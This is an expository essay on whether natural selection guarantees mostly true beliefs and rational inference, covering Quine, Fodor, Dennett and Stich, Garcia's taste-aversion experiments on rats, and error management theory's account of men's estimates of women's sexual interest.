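# Whether natural selection guarantees mostly true beliefs and rational inference

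## The argument that evolution made us mostly right

The argument from natural selection is an argument in the philosophy of mind that humans, and any other animals with beliefs, believe mostly truths and reason mostly well. An animal that mistakes thin ice for thick drowns and leaves no more young. According to the argument, such deaths remove bad ways of forming beliefs over many generations and leave the good ones, so animals alive today should have fairly reliable minds. The philosophers W. V. O. Quine, Jerry Fodor and Daniel Dennett put forward versions between the late 1960s and the 1980s.

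During the same years, experimental psychologists were reporting that people make predictable mistakes in logic and probability. In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (1985) pointed out that if the argument were right, any researchers who claimed to have found widespread and systematic irrationality in humans would have to be misinterpreting their results. Critics answer that selection favours traits only for their effect on reproduction, and that a mechanism that is biased, error-prone or needs few resources may serve reproduction better than an accurate one.

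Following the dispute requires defining three terms. *Fitness* is expected reproductive success. Natural selection favors only what raises fitness, so it favors health, comfort and truth only to the extent that they do. A way of forming beliefs is *reliable* if it yields mostly true beliefs in a stated environment. The definition includes the environment because reliability can depend on it. For example, judging a hill's distance by how hazy it looks works tolerably on an ordinary day but badly in fog. *Rational inference* is reasoning that meets the standards of logic, probability theory and good use of evidence.

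Reliability and rational inference often go together, but either can occur without the other. A juror who weighs planted evidence with perfect care reasons rationally but convicts an innocent man. Someone who believes everything in an accurate almanac because he likes the colour of its cover has a reliable method but no good reason for using it.

### What Quine, Fodor and Dennett claimed

The best-known statement of the argument comes from Quine's *Natural Kinds* (1969), which discusses induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. "Every reasonable expectation depends on resemblance of circumstances", Quine wrote. People expect a mushroom to poison them because it looks like one that poisoned somebody before. If the human sense of resemblance had nothing to do with how things behave, such expectations would fail all the time. Quine's half-joking explanation for why they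 don't is that creatures which persistently get their inductions wrong have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind".

Quine was more guarded than the joke suggests. In a longer passage, reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he wrote that the sense of similarity is "presumably" a product of natural selection, but only insofar as it gives people reasonable success in their "primitive inductions and expectations". He added that people's standards of similarity move away from this animal sense as they grow up and take up science. He therefore credited selection with everyday expectations but not with physics or statistics. Even in the joke, he claimed only a "tendency" to die, so some creatures with bad inductive habits could survive.

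Fodor extended the argument from induction to deduction. In "Three Cheers for Propositional Attitudes" (1981), he claimed that under Darwinian selection, organisms either know the elements of logic or die. Taken literally, this is too strong, since oysters know no logic and have survived. Fodor presumably meant organisms that reason. An epigraph in Hanna's *Rationality and Logic* (2006) quotes his similar remark that, for all we now know, cognition is "saturated with rationality through and through". Fodor later became far more sceptical about what we can conclude about truth from selection.

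Dennett made the most use of the idea. In a 1971 essay he considered what we could assume about exotic creatures on another planet. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a reprint of a paper from the early 1980s, reports that Dennett thought we could treat them as rational agents if we had reason to suppose that "a process of natural selection has been in effect". On Stich's reading, the creatures' history alone would justify the assumption, without any study of their brains or habits. A decade later, in *True Believers* (1981), later a chapter of his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett applied the same thought to people. He wrote that "evolution has designed human beings to be rational", and that our evolutionary history "guarantees that using the intentional strategy on us is a safe bet".

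### The intentional stance

Dennett's "intentional strategy", or intentional stance, is a method of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. Two other methods are more familiar. One uses the object's physical make-up and the laws of physics, which is how a cook knows what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The other ignores the physics and relies on the object's design, so almost anybody can say when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Some systems are too complicated for either method, and it is often easier to treat them as rational agents. The predictor works out which beliefs and desires the object ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

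In a typical chess position, a player has many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. Someone who assumes that the opponent wants to win and can see the board will rarely predict the exact move, but can narrow the options to those few. Dennett argues that this strategy works on people almost all the time, on most other mammals most of the time, and to some degree even on clams and thermostats. His official view is that anything whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense.

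The rule for working out a system's beliefs is to attribute to it every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience so far has made available to it. A woman who has been standing in her kitchen with her eyes open believes that there is a kettle on the stove, if kettles matter to her, but she has no belief about the number of tiles on the wall, though she could easily have counted them. Dennett admits that the rule credits people with too many beliefs, since they forget things, and that it leaves out the false beliefs everybody has. He says that a false belief requires a special history, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool rightly believes that he is in a bar, that the stool is a yard away, and that he seems to see a snake on it.

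Dennett concludes that believers mainly believe truths. He suggests that if anyone could devise an agreed way of counting beliefs, all but a small portion of a person's beliefs, "say, less than ten percent", would fall under the rule. The figure is a guess, and Dennett doubts that such a method is possible.

Whether most of our beliefs are true also depends heavily on what counts as a belief. Dennett gives the example of the Greek philosopher Democritus, whose physics he supposes, for the sake of argument, to have been entirely false. Democritus still knew which house he lived in and what to look for in a good pair of sandals, and perception gave him millions of passing beliefs as he went about his day. Dennett reserves the word "belief" for everyday beliefs like these and calls sophisticated, verbally formulated convictions "opinions". He thinks this distinction makes the claim that most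 beliefs are true nearly trivial. He may well be right, but a nearly trivial claim is a weak defence of human reason. A person could be right about everyday objects, wrong about medicine, risk and the character of his neighbours, and bad at reasoning about all of them.

Dennett's short explanation of why the intentional stance works so well on people is that evolution designed them, much as an engineer designs a thermostat to be predictable. He calls this answer true but "strikingly uninformative", because it doesn't explain how the machinery in the head works. In the same essay, he grants that nobody is perfectly rational, all-observant, or immune to fatigue and faulty design. By the time of *The evolution of misbelief* (McKay and Dennett, 2009), he was treating the link between true belief and fitness as a default presumption and examining the exceptions.

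Dennett also has a reason for expecting rationality that doesn't depend on evolution. He holds that attributing beliefs to something already involves treating it as rational, so a thoroughly irrational believer makes no sense. Stich replies that people easily attribute bad reasoning to one another, as long as they can imagine making the same mistake. Their dispute is about the concept of belief, so no discovery about natural selection could settle it. But evidence can count against the argument from natural selection, which rests on a claim about the history of living things.

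### The argument in four steps

Dennett never wrote the evolutionary argument out in full. He conceded that he had left the relation between rationality and evolution "so open-ended that it is hard to argue against efficiently", in words that Stich quotes back at him. Stich therefore built the argument himself from Dennett's hints and those of other writers, and was frank that Dennett may only have flirted with it. Feldman (1988), in *Rationality, Reliability, and Natural Selection*, gives nearly the same chain of reasoning and calls it tempting. Slightly rearranged, it runs:

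1. True beliefs are fitter than false ones. In general, a creature copes better with its environment, and so outcompetes others of its species, if more of its beliefs are true.
2. So natural selection favours reliable strategies for forming beliefs.
3. Reliable strategies are rational strategies.
4. So creatures with a long history of natural selection behind them, human beings included, reason rationally.

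The opening claim is appealing because beliefs guide action. A thirsty animal will find water if it is right about where the water is, but only by luck if it is wrong. Such luck does not last over thousands of generations, so a defender of the argument can accept any number of cases in which a mistake happened to save somebody's life, and Stich's version allows for these exceptions. To seriously weaken the argument, a critic has to find a kind of error that is beneficial again and again.

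The argument has to move from beliefs to strategies because offspring do not inherit their parents' beliefs through their genes. A fox can, however, inherit a way of forming beliefs, such as how quickly it learns from a bad experience or how far it generalises from one farmer to the next. Each strategy produces thousands of beliefs in a lifetime, and its fitness depends on their combined effect. This is a problem for the argument because the combined effect is not the same as the share of beliefs that are true, since ten trivial errors may do less harm than one grave one. Stich objects that selection may favour a strategy that is usually wrong but right when it matters most.

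Equating reliable strategies with rational ones is a philosophical claim that biology cannot establish. The examples of the juror and the almanac reader suggest that the two differ, though some philosophers hold that good reasoning is just reasoning that tends to produce true beliefs. Even a philosopher who sets those examples aside has to say in which environment a strategy must be reliable, since selection can have tested strategies only in our ancestors' surroundings, and people now reason about reactor failures and the causes of cancer. Stich complains that the argument moves "almost unnoticeably" from strategies that yield true beliefs in the natural environment to strategies that are rational.

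Feldman also objects to the argument, though he thinks some of Stich's criticisms fail because they rely on unsubstantiated interpretations of psychological experiments. He agrees with Stich that selection need not favour only, or even mainly, reliable strategies. He also argues that, even if selection did favour them, the fact that rational strategies are advantageous would not show that we use them.

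### Between favouring and guaranteeing

Feldman's point depends on the difference between favouring a trait and guaranteeing it, which the wording of the argument tends to hide. Selection favours a trait if creatures that have it leave more offspring, on average, than creatures that have some available alternative. A guarantee means that the creatures alive today have the trait, and a good deal has to happen before a favoured trait reaches that point.

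Natural selection can spread only the variants that mutation happens to supply. If none of our ancestors had a brain disposed to handle probabilities correctly, selection could not have spread that disposition, however useful it would have been.

The trait must also be worth its price. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful strategy gets 95 beliefs in 100 right and a rough one gets 85, and that each true belief adds one unit of fitness while a false one adds nothing. The careful strategy is ahead by 10. Now suppose that it needs a larger brain and more time, which together cost 15 units more than the rough strategy needs. The rough strategy wins by 5. Put generally, the more reliable strategy comes out ahead only if

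(*p* − *q*) × *v* > *c*,

where *p* and *q* are the shares of true beliefs that the careful and the rough strategy yield, *v* is what it would be worth to have all of one's beliefs true instead of none, and *c* is the extra cost of the careful strategy. Nothing in the formula favours accuracy at any price. It is also generous to the argument, since it treats every true belief as equally valuable and every mistake as equally bad.

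Chance also affects which mutations spread. A helpful mutation begins in a single individual, who may die in an accident before reproducing. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that a new mutation with a small advantage *s* has a probability of only about 2*s* of eventually spreading through a large population. A mutation with a one per cent advantage therefore disappears about 98 times in 100, even though selection favours it from the start.

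A defender can fairly reply that populations are large and evolutionary time is long, so a useful mutation that vanishes once may arise again, and a big advantage is unlikely to be lost for good. This is a reason to expect evolved creatures to be good at the tasks their ancestors' lives depended on. But evidence can outweigh this expectation, and only a guarantee would entitle a philosopher to tell psychologists, without looking at their data, that they must have misread it.

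Dennett's sentence supports only the modest claim that treating people as rational is "a safe bet". A safe bet can still lose occasionally, and someone who predicts that drivers will stop at red lights will usually be right even if drivers are poor at statistics. On this reading, the claim is plausible, but it is too weak to rule out systematic errors of reasoning in matters where nobody relies on the assumption of rationality to predict what people will do.

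### What "rational" means in the argument

There remains a difficulty with the word on which the whole argument turns. The zoologist Alex Kacelnik, in a chapter of 2006, proposed that people who argue about the rationality of animals are using one word for separate properties. The philosopher António Zilhão, in *Cognition and Rationality*, takes up the proposal and applies it to the human case. The properties are these:

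- *Psychological rationality* belongs to a creature with a connected network of beliefs and desires. Many writers also take it to concern process, that is, whether the creature arrives at its beliefs by good reasoning. Rational inference belongs under this heading.
- *Economic rationality* belongs to a creature whose choices are consistent with one another, so that an observer can describe it as maximising its own expected utility. How it arrives at the choices does not matter. Rational choice, meaning the choice that best serves one's own goals given one's beliefs, with consistent preferences, is close to this.
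- *Biological rationality* belongs to a creature that behaves as if it were maximising its fitness in the environment where the behaviour evolved. It need not reason, and it need not have preferences in any ordinary sense.

An experiment that Zilhão describes shows that maximizing a reward is different from reasoning well. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a reward and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. An economist's textbook agent accepts any offer above zero, but human players generally turn down low offers, which they call unfair. When Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007) devised a version for chimpanzees, the proposers almost always made selfish offers and the responders almost always accepted anything above zero. The chimpanzees behaved like the textbook agent, but nobody infers from this that they are better at reasoning.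 The human players were not necessarily irrational either, because a person who cares about fairness as well as money can refuse a low offer without being inconsistent.

Zilhão observes that the rival schools in the study of human rationality all appeal to reasonable-looking evolutionary considerations but draw contradictory conclusions from them. He argues that they have changed the meaning of "rational" without noticing, and he restates one popular argument to show the change: natural creatures are biologically rational; in cognitively sophisticated creatures, biological rationality implies economic rationality; human beings are cognitively sophisticated; therefore human beings are economically rational. The restatement shows that the argument depends on the claim that fitness brings consistent choice with it. Writers who use the single word "rational" throughout can leave that claim unstated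 and undefended.

The argument from natural selection has the same weakness. Natural selection can, at best, explain why creatures are biologically rational, but Dennett's defenders need a conclusion about psychological rationality, since the psychologists' experiments are about how people reason. The argument gets from one to the other only if what is fit is reliable and what is reliable is rational.

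One could avoid having to argue from natural selection to rationality by defining a rational strategy as one that selection favours. Stich warns against this because it would make the conclusion a tautology and miss the point of the experiments. They aim to show that people violate the standards of logic, probability theory and decision theory, not that people use strategies that did not evolve.

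### Where the evidence bears on the argument

Several kinds of evidence challenge the claim that true beliefs are fitter than false ones. Flattering beliefs about oneself may be false but improve fitness. Simulations of creatures that perceive payoffs instead of facts test whether accurate perception wins when the conditions of the competition are fully specified. A thought experiment about a man who flees tigers because of false beliefs raises the more radical possibility that behaviour could be fit even if the beliefs behind it were all false.

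Natural selection may have produced habits of judgement that are often wrong, but wrong in the less harmful direction. Possible examples are rats' avoidance of a food after one illness and men's estimates of women's sexual interest. These cases test the argument's step from natural selection to reliable strategies. Rules of thumb that ignore most of the evidence test a different step, which equates being reliable with being rational. Such a rule may give accurate answers even though it breaks the usual advice to take all the evidence into account.

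Students' errors in the card selection task bear directly on the conclusion that evolved creatures reason rationally, because the task has a correct answer in elementary logic. When foraging animals choose A over B, B over C and C over A, they provide a test of the corresponding conclusion about choice, which holds only if fitness brings consistent preferences. An AI system that inferred what people want by assuming their choices are rational would be relying on that second conclusion, and it would get their wishes wrong wherever the assumption was false.

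## Rats that avoid a food after one illness

A rat that falls ill after tasting a new food will often refuse that food for weeks, even if it did not cause the illness. Stich used this behaviour as his main example against the claim that natural selection favours reliable ways of forming beliefs. The psychologist John Garcia came across it in the early 1950s while studying the effects of radiation on rats at a US Navy laboratory in San Francisco. According to American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning* (2015), Garcia noticed that after radiation had made the rats sick, they avoided water from plastic bottles but still drank from glass ones. He suspected that the plastic gave the water a taste that the rats connected with the sickness.

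### What Garcia and others found

To test his suspicion, Garcia gave rats water sweetened with saccharin while exposing them to gamma radiation. One such pairing produced an aversion to saccharin that lasted over a month. Garcia (1981) explains in *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe* that the experiment, published in 1955, had six groups, three of which drank sweet water and three plain water. When the rats could later choose between the two, those that had drunk sweet water avoided it, more strongly at higher radiation doses. The others did not avoid saccharin, so radiation sickness alone had not put them off sweet things. Instead, they showed some aversion to plain water, even though it was familiar.

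Stich describes the radiation doses in this research as substantial, but some were small. Garcia recalls that a colleague worried reviewers would find it hard to accept that such low doses could produce an aversion. *The Use of X Rays as the Unconditioned Stimulus in Five-Hundred-Day-Old Rats* (1963) notes that some investigators had found no aversion below 200 roentgens (a unit of exposure to X-rays and gamma rays), while others had produced one with a total of 10 roentgens.

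The delay between taste and illness surprised psychologists most, because in many other learning experiments a gap of more than a few seconds prevents an animal from connecting two events. In 1966 Garcia's group gave rats sweet water and later injected them with a drug that causes nausea. Delays of up to 30 minutes hardly weakened the rats' aversion to the sweet water. A year later James Smith and David Roll tested delays of up to 12 hours. *A Tribute to James C. Smith in Celebration of His 90th Birthday* (Spector, 2019) describes their experiment in detail. They took thirsty rats that were used to drinking water for 20 minutes a day and replaced the water with a 0.1 per cent saccharin solution. They then gave the rats 100 roentgens of X-rays after a delay of 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 6 or 12 hours, depending on the group. Control rats received a sham exposure. For the next two days each rat had a bottle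 of water and a bottle of saccharin, which the experimenters swapped halfway through in case the rat preferred one side of the cage.

The irradiated rats drank less saccharin than the controls at every delay, but the result at 12 hours, the delay Stich mentions, was only marginally significant. When Smith and Roll repeated the experiment with sugar, the longest delay that still produced an aversion was 6 hours.

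Garcia also found that rats associate illness with some cues more readily than others. In another 1966 experiment, he and Robert Koelling had rats taste something sweet, or set off a flashing light and a clicking noise, whenever they licked a drinking spout. Some rats then received X-rays, which made them ill, and others received an electric shock to the feet. The sick rats avoided the sweet water but not the bright, noisy water, while the shocked rats did the opposite. In a second version, which used the size and taste of food pellets, illness made rats avoid a taste but not a size, and shock had the opposite effect. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, a later review, points out that the bright-noisy-water experiment lacked important controls, which later research supplied.

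Garcia's rats seldom avoided the compartment where they had received radiation, and when they did, the avoidance took longer to develop and was less stable than their aversion to a taste. Stich slightly overstates the result when he says that the rats acquire no aversion to the cage in which they ate the food.

Novelty can matter more than recency. If a rat drinks a familiar liquid and a new one before falling ill, it develops a much stronger aversion to the new one, even if it drank the familiar one last. This makes sense because the rat has already drunk the familiar liquid many times without harm. Novelty is not essential, however. Garcia lists experiments in which rats, coyotes, hawks and children came to avoid familiar foods.

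### Stich's use of the experiments

After one illness, Stich writes, the rat behaves as though it believed that anything with the same taste would make it deathly ill. He takes this strategy to be innate and "surely the result of natural selection", and asks how often the resulting beliefs are true. In the laboratory they are false, because radiation caused the illness. In the wild, Stich suspects, rats catch all sorts of infections that food does not carry, as people do. If more than half of the illnesses that set off an aversion have some cause other than a distinctive food, most of the beliefs the strategy produces are false.

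Natural selection could still favour the strategy, because a rat that wrongly gives up a harmless food has to eat something else, while one that wrongly goes back to a poison may die. This caution protected rats and mice that British researchers tried to poison during the Second World War. The animals nibbled the bait, fell ill, recovered and stopped eating it. According to American Scientist, they could have gone on living off other foods in the field.

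Stich admits that he knows of no studies of what makes wild rats ill. He says his argument doesn't need any, because his point is that if his guess were right, it "would pose no puzzle for the student of natural selection". This is a fair argument against a guarantee. Anyone who claims to know from evolutionary theory alone that evolved strategies yield mostly true beliefs must hold that the theory rules out strategies that are usually wrong, and it doesn't, whatever the facts about rats. But the possibility of such strategies doesn't show that they are common, or that humans have any.

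There is some reason to doubt the guess itself. It should concern the share of illnesses leading to an aversion that come from food, rather than the share of all rat illnesses that do. The strategy already excludes some irrelevant cases, since pain in the feet does not put a rat off a taste, and a rat is less likely to avoid a food it has often eaten safely. The illnesses that do lead to an aversion may well come from food more often than rat illnesses in general.

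But the screening is crude. Green and Rachlin, in *Learned taste aversions in rats as a function of delay*, found that rats avoided saccharin after a spin on a turntable, even when they had drunk it up to 9 hours earlier. Humans make similar mistakes. The psychologist Ilene Bernstein gave children an unusual ice cream just before chemotherapy, and they later ate less of it than children who had not had the ice cream and chemotherapy together. Without a count of illnesses in wild rats, nobody can say whether their aversions are mostly mistaken.

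### Whether an aversion is a belief

A defender of the argument can object that the rat merely dislikes the taste and has no false belief. McKay and Dennett's working definition of a belief is a state of an organism that embodies its endorsement of some state of affairs as actual. Under this definition, the rat has a false belief if it endorses the idea that saccharin causes illness, but it could find saccharin disgusting without endorsing anything.

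Garcia's observations favour the second description. He reports that rats can learn to treat a flavour as a sign that a shock is coming and use it to avoid the shock. After an illness, they simply stop liking the flavour. They gape, retch and rub their chins on the floor, and Garcia remarks that this difference can't be inferred from how much they drink. *Conditioned taste aversion versus avoidance* (2019) similarly distinguishes goal-directed behaviour, which brings an animal to a substance or keeps it away, from mouth reflexes such as gaping. Animals can acquire both through experience, so a rat that leaves the saccharin alone may be avoiding a danger, a taste it has come to hate, or both.

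The human case also suggests that people can be averse to a food without believing it made them ill. A child may know that the drug made her sick and still be unable to bring herself to eat the ice cream.

Stich anticipated the objection and said that it "misses the essential point". He argued that selection could lead to strategies of inference that are usually wrong but right when it counts, just as it leads to aversions to foods that are mostly harmless. This answer leaves the possibility open, but it makes the rats an analogy for such strategies rather than an example of them. If a change of taste can protect a rat from poison without giving it a false belief, why would a false belief ever be needed? The same question arises whenever a cautious policy of action would be enough.

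Dennett in particular would find it awkward to deny that rats have beliefs, since he applies the intentional stance to most mammals. But the stance attributes desires as well as beliefs, so he could say that the rat no longer wants saccharin instead of saying that it thinks the saccharin is dangerous. Both descriptions predict that the rat will drink the water, so an observer cannot tell from its choice of bottle which one is right.

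### Counting the rat's beliefs

Even if the rat has beliefs about its food, whether most of them are true depends on which ones we count. Stich counts only those formed after an illness, but rats also seem to learn which foods are safe.

The evidence comes from *"Learned Safety" as a Mechanism in Long-Delay Taste-Aversion Learning in Rats* (Kalat and Rozin, 1973), which tested two explanations for why a rat's aversion to a taste is weaker when illness follows after a longer delay. One is that the rat's memory of the taste fades. The other, which Kalat and Rozin proposed, is that the rat at first treats a new taste as possibly dangerous and gradually reclassifies it as safe as the hours pass without illness. They gave one group of rats a new solution half an hour before poisoning them with lithium chloride. Another group drank it twice, 4 hours and half an hour before the poison.

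Rats that drank twice learned a weaker aversion than those that drank once. If memory were the problem, the second drink should have refreshed it and left them with an aversion at least as strong. Kalat and Rozin got the same result in all four versions of the experiment, which between them used three solutions and, in one version, shorter delays. They also found that a single drink three weeks before the poisoning reduced the aversion about as much as a drink the day before, so the rats had not forgotten the taste.

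These "this is safe" beliefs can greatly raise the share of a rat's beliefs that are true. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a wild rat tries 50 foods and falls ill after 10 of them, but only 3 of those 10 caused the illness. Its beliefs about harmful foods are then 30 per cent true. If it correctly learns that the other 40 foods are safe, 43 of its 50 beliefs about food are true, or 86 per cent. If every later meal of a safe food counts as another true belief, the figure approaches 100 per cent.

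Whether the rat's beliefs are false also depends on how they are worded. If the rat believes of each suspect food that it *will* cause illness, it is wrong 7 times out of 10. If it believes only that the food *might* be dangerous, it may never be wrong. Some rats fit neither description. Kalat and Rozin concede that their account sounds odd, since it says that the same rat is averse to a drink and has learned that the drink is safe. They propose that such a rat is in conflict. One could count this as one true belief and one false one, or as a single belief held with middling confidence, and the rat's behaviour is consistent with both.

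A defender of the argument can therefore say that Stich has singled out the worst part of a good strategy. Kalat and Rozin's theory gives this some support, because it explains aversions partly by how animals learn that a food is safe. Stich could reply that he is assessing a narrower strategy, that of judging a food on the basis of an illness. Philosophers who define good reasoning by its reliability face the same difficulty, known as the generality problem. Any particular belief results from many strategies at once, some broader than others, and these can differ in how often they produce true beliefs.

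The narrow count is usually the relevant one in the dispute about human reasoning. A doctor who misdiagnoses 7 out of 10 sick patients is bad at diagnosing illness, even if she has correctly told thousands of healthy people that they are healthy. Psychologists who study errors of reasoning likewise ask how well people handle a particular kind of problem, and having many true beliefs about other things doesn't show that people handle it well.

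### Feldman's criticism and Dennett's cautious beast

Feldman complains that Stich relies on unsubstantiated interpretations of psychological experiments, and this fits the rat case quite well. Feldman's references include the 1972 chapter by Garcia and two colleagues that Stich drew on. The experimenters measured how much the rats drank or ate. Stich had to attribute a belief to the rats, decide what its content was, and guess how often it would be true in the wild.

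Feldman rejects some of Stich's evidence but accepts the principle about what selection can favour that Stich wanted it to illustrate. The principle does not depend on the rat example, because it follows from the fact that selection favours traits that increase reproduction and that some mistakes reduce reproduction more than others.

Dennett had accepted a limited version of it himself. A footnote in *The Intentional Stance* describes a beast that has to judge which rivals it can beat in a fight. It should know that it will lose to the most ferocious and can defeat the obvious weaklings. In between, Dennett suggests, it may do better to underrate itself and believe that it cannot beat some rivals that it could beat. This caution requires less fine discrimination and protects the beast on a bad day or against a lucky blow. Dennett adds that the beast could avoid doubtful fights without holding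 any false belief, but that this arrangement might take more resources to build.

He presents the case as an exception to a general rule that true beliefs are more useful than false ones. It is a milder exception than Stich's, because the beast misjudges only rivals near the borderline and could be right about most of the animals it meets, while Stich's rat could be wrong about most of the foods it avoids. Both cases contradict the idea that selection must push every mechanism towards the greatest possible accuracy. The possibility Stich describes also rules out the weaker guarantee that each mechanism will be right more often than not.

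Neither case counts against the claim that an evolved creature's beliefs are mostly true. A rat that blames the wrong food for its illness can still be right about where the water is, which tunnel leads home and whether there is a cat in the room. By Dennett's way of attributing beliefs, it acquires true beliefs like these at every waking moment, and they could easily outnumber its mistakes about food. But a defender who falls back on this claim can't use it against particular experiments. A psychologist can't judge whether a habit of inference, such as blaming the newest food, is any good from the fact that the creature is mostly right about its surroundings.

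## Men's estimates of women's sexual interest

Error management theory extends the reasoning about rats and poison to any judgement that can go wrong in two ways. Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, proposed that if one kind of error has regularly reduced fitness more than the other, natural selection will favour a bias towards the less harmful kind. They began with earlier reports by psychologists that men tend to think women are more interested in sex with them than the women say they are.

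A man judging whether a woman is sexually interested in him can make two mistakes. He may think she is when she isn't (a false positive), which leads to some embarrassment and wasted effort, or he may fail to notice that she is (a false negative) and lose a chance to father a child. Haselton and Buss argue that the false negative was the worse mistake for men in the past, because the number of children a man had depended mainly on how many women would sleep with him. Selection would then have favoured men who tended to overestimate women's interest.

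By contrast, a woman judging whether a man would stay and help raise a child had more to lose by wrongly trusting him than by wrongly doubting him. Misplaced trust could leave her alone with a baby, which in harsh conditions might mean the baby's death, while misplaced doubt usually lost her only some time. Haselton and Buss therefore predicted that women would underestimate men's willingness to commit.

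### Why more mistakes can cost less

The theory rests on a short calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the woman is interested, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. If the man approaches her, he is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so his expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If he holds back, he is wrong with probability *p*, and his expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Approaching is cheaper when the second figure is larger than the first, and a little algebra turns this into a rule. He should act as if she is interested whenever

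*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If an unwanted approach and a missed chance would reduce a man's fitness equally, he should approach a woman only if she is more likely to be interested than not. If a missed chance would reduce it nine times as much, he should approach whenever the probability that she is interested is above 0.1, which can include cases where he is fairly sure that she will turn him down.

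Suppose that 100 women smile at him over the years, and that a smile means interest one time in five. If he approaches all of them, he is wrong 80 times and loses 80 units. If he approaches none, he is wrong only 20 times, but he loses 9 units each time, or 180 in total. Always approaching makes him wrong four times as often, but he loses less than half as much.

One error need not be much worse than the other to lower the threshold considerably. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, derive the same threshold as 1/(1 + *z*), where *z* is how many times as harmful the worse error is. The threshold falls fastest when *z* is small. Raising *z* from 1 to 3 lowers it from 50 to 25 per cent, while raising *z* from 9 to 19 lowers it only from 10 to 5 per cent.

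This makes the theory widely applicable, perhaps too widely. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) argue in *The evolution of error* that two kinds of error have almost never reduced fitness by exactly the same amount over evolutionary time, so such biases should be normal throughout the animal world. But if nearly every judgement ought to be biased, finding a bias is weak support for the theory. Researchers also have to predict its direction, which requires an independent estimate of how much each error reduced our ancestors' fitness.

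Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, use signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise, to restate the rule in terms of how much evidence a creature should require. In their example, an animal sees something long and thin in the grass, in a place with nine sticks for every snake. It loses 1 unit by jumping away from a stick and up to 50 by failing to notice a snake. If the loss is 50, the animal should jump even when a stick is more than five times as likely as a snake to produce what it sees. Since sticks are also nine times as common, the probability of a snake at that threshold is about 2 per cent, which agrees with the simpler formula (1/51).

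Haselton and Nettle call an animal unbiased if it accepts whichever possibility makes the evidence more likely. McKay and Efferson point out that this rule is the most accurate only when the two possibilities are equally common. Where snakes are rare, an animal trying to be right as often as possible would demand much stronger evidence before concluding that it had seen one. By Haselton and Nettle's standard, that animal would be biased against believing that a snake is present.

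### Whether men really overestimate

Much of the later research builds on an experiment that the psychologist Antonia Abbey published in 1982. Two strangers, a man and a woman, had a short conversation while another man and woman watched from hiding. The male observers rated the woman's sexual intent higher than the female observers did. Since the male observers were not taking part in the conversation, their ratings can hardly have been an attempt to pursue her.

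Haselton and Buss tested their new prediction about commitment in two studies, of 217 and 289 people. They asked how strongly various kinds of dating behaviour indicate a wish to commit or a wish for sex. In both studies women saw less commitment in men's behaviour than men did. In the larger study they also asked men about their own sisters, and the men's usual overestimate of sexual intent disappeared. This counts against the idea that men see sexual intent in every woman, although a man also knows his sister better than he knows women in general.

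Haselton later asked people to recall occasions when someone of the other sex had misjudged their interest. Women remembered more men who had overestimated their interest than men who had underestimated it. Mons Bendixen got the same result for women when he repeated the survey in 2014 with 308 Norwegian students. But these memories are poor evidence of what the men believed. To a woman, a man who thinks he has one chance in five and tries anyway looks much like one who is sure of success. She also seldom hears about the men who wrongly decided that she wasn't interested.

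In *The Misperception of Sexual Interest*, Perilloux, Easton and Buss (2012) had 96 men and 103 women talk to five partners each, for three minutes at a time, and rate their own interest and their partner's. This let them compare each man's estimate with the woman's own answer. Earlier studies of this kind had relied on a single conversation per person, so a result might depend on one unusual partner. On average, the men overestimated the women's interest, and the women underestimated the men's. The men's overestimates were larger among those who wanted casual sex or thought themselves attractive, and larger when the woman was more attractive.

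Error management theory can explain the last result on the grounds that a missed chance with an attractive woman would have been a greater loss. A simpler explanation is that people assume others feel as they do. A man who is attracted to a woman supposes that she is attracted to him, and since men in these studies report more sexual interest than women, they overestimate more often. Anthony Lee and colleagues tested this in 2020 on 1,226 people who took part in speed dating. They found the usual difference between the sexes, but it became negligible once they accounted for each person's interest in the partner and openness to casual sex.

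Projection of this kind is compatible with error management, because selection could have raised men's estimates of women's desire by leading men to project their own. But projection also explains why women, who report less interest, attribute less to men, and it requires no assumption about the consequences of mistakes in the past. It therefore seems the simpler explanation here. If it is right, men's estimates are still inaccurate, but the inaccuracy may be a side effect that selection never favoured for its own sake.

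The studies compare men's estimates with the interest women report, and Carin Perilloux and Robert Kurzban asked in 2015 whether women understate their interest. If a woman's real interest is 5 on a seven-point scale, but she reports 3 and the man guesses 5, he will appear to have overestimated by two points even though he was right. Women may have reasons to understate their interest, such as protecting their reputation or not encouraging men too soon. Men's reports of commitment raise the same doubt, since men may claim to be more willing to commit than they are.

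Johnson and colleagues suggest that if men regularly read too much into women's behaviour, women should become more guarded, and men should then read even more into whatever signs remain. In such an arms race, a man who credits a woman with more interest than she shows could be correctly allowing for her caution. Whether he is biased then depends on whether he allows too much, and neither her behaviour nor her questionnaire answers would settle that.

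Male and female observers can disagree about a woman's sexual interest without either reasoning badly. McKay and Efferson note that people with the same information cannot both be unbiased if they reach different conclusions, but add that men and women grow up with different experiences and so may bring different expectations to the laboratory. Suppose that a smile is twice as likely from an interested woman as from an uninterested one. After seeing a woman smile, an observer who had expected 10 per cent of women to be interested should put the chance that she is interested at about 18 per cent, while one who had expected 30 per cent should put it at about 46 per cent. McKay and Efferson regard this explanation as only a possibility, and they find Haselton and Buss's evidence against a related one convincing.

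### Sounds, snakes and biases that people learn

Error management theorists claim many other cases, some unrelated to courtship. John Neuhoff had people listen to loudspeakers that moved along cables, and they judged a sound that was getting louder to be closer than an equally distant one that was getting fainter. This error is the safer one, because it is better to be ready too early for an approaching object than too late. People also overestimate how often pictures of snakes coincide with electric shocks.

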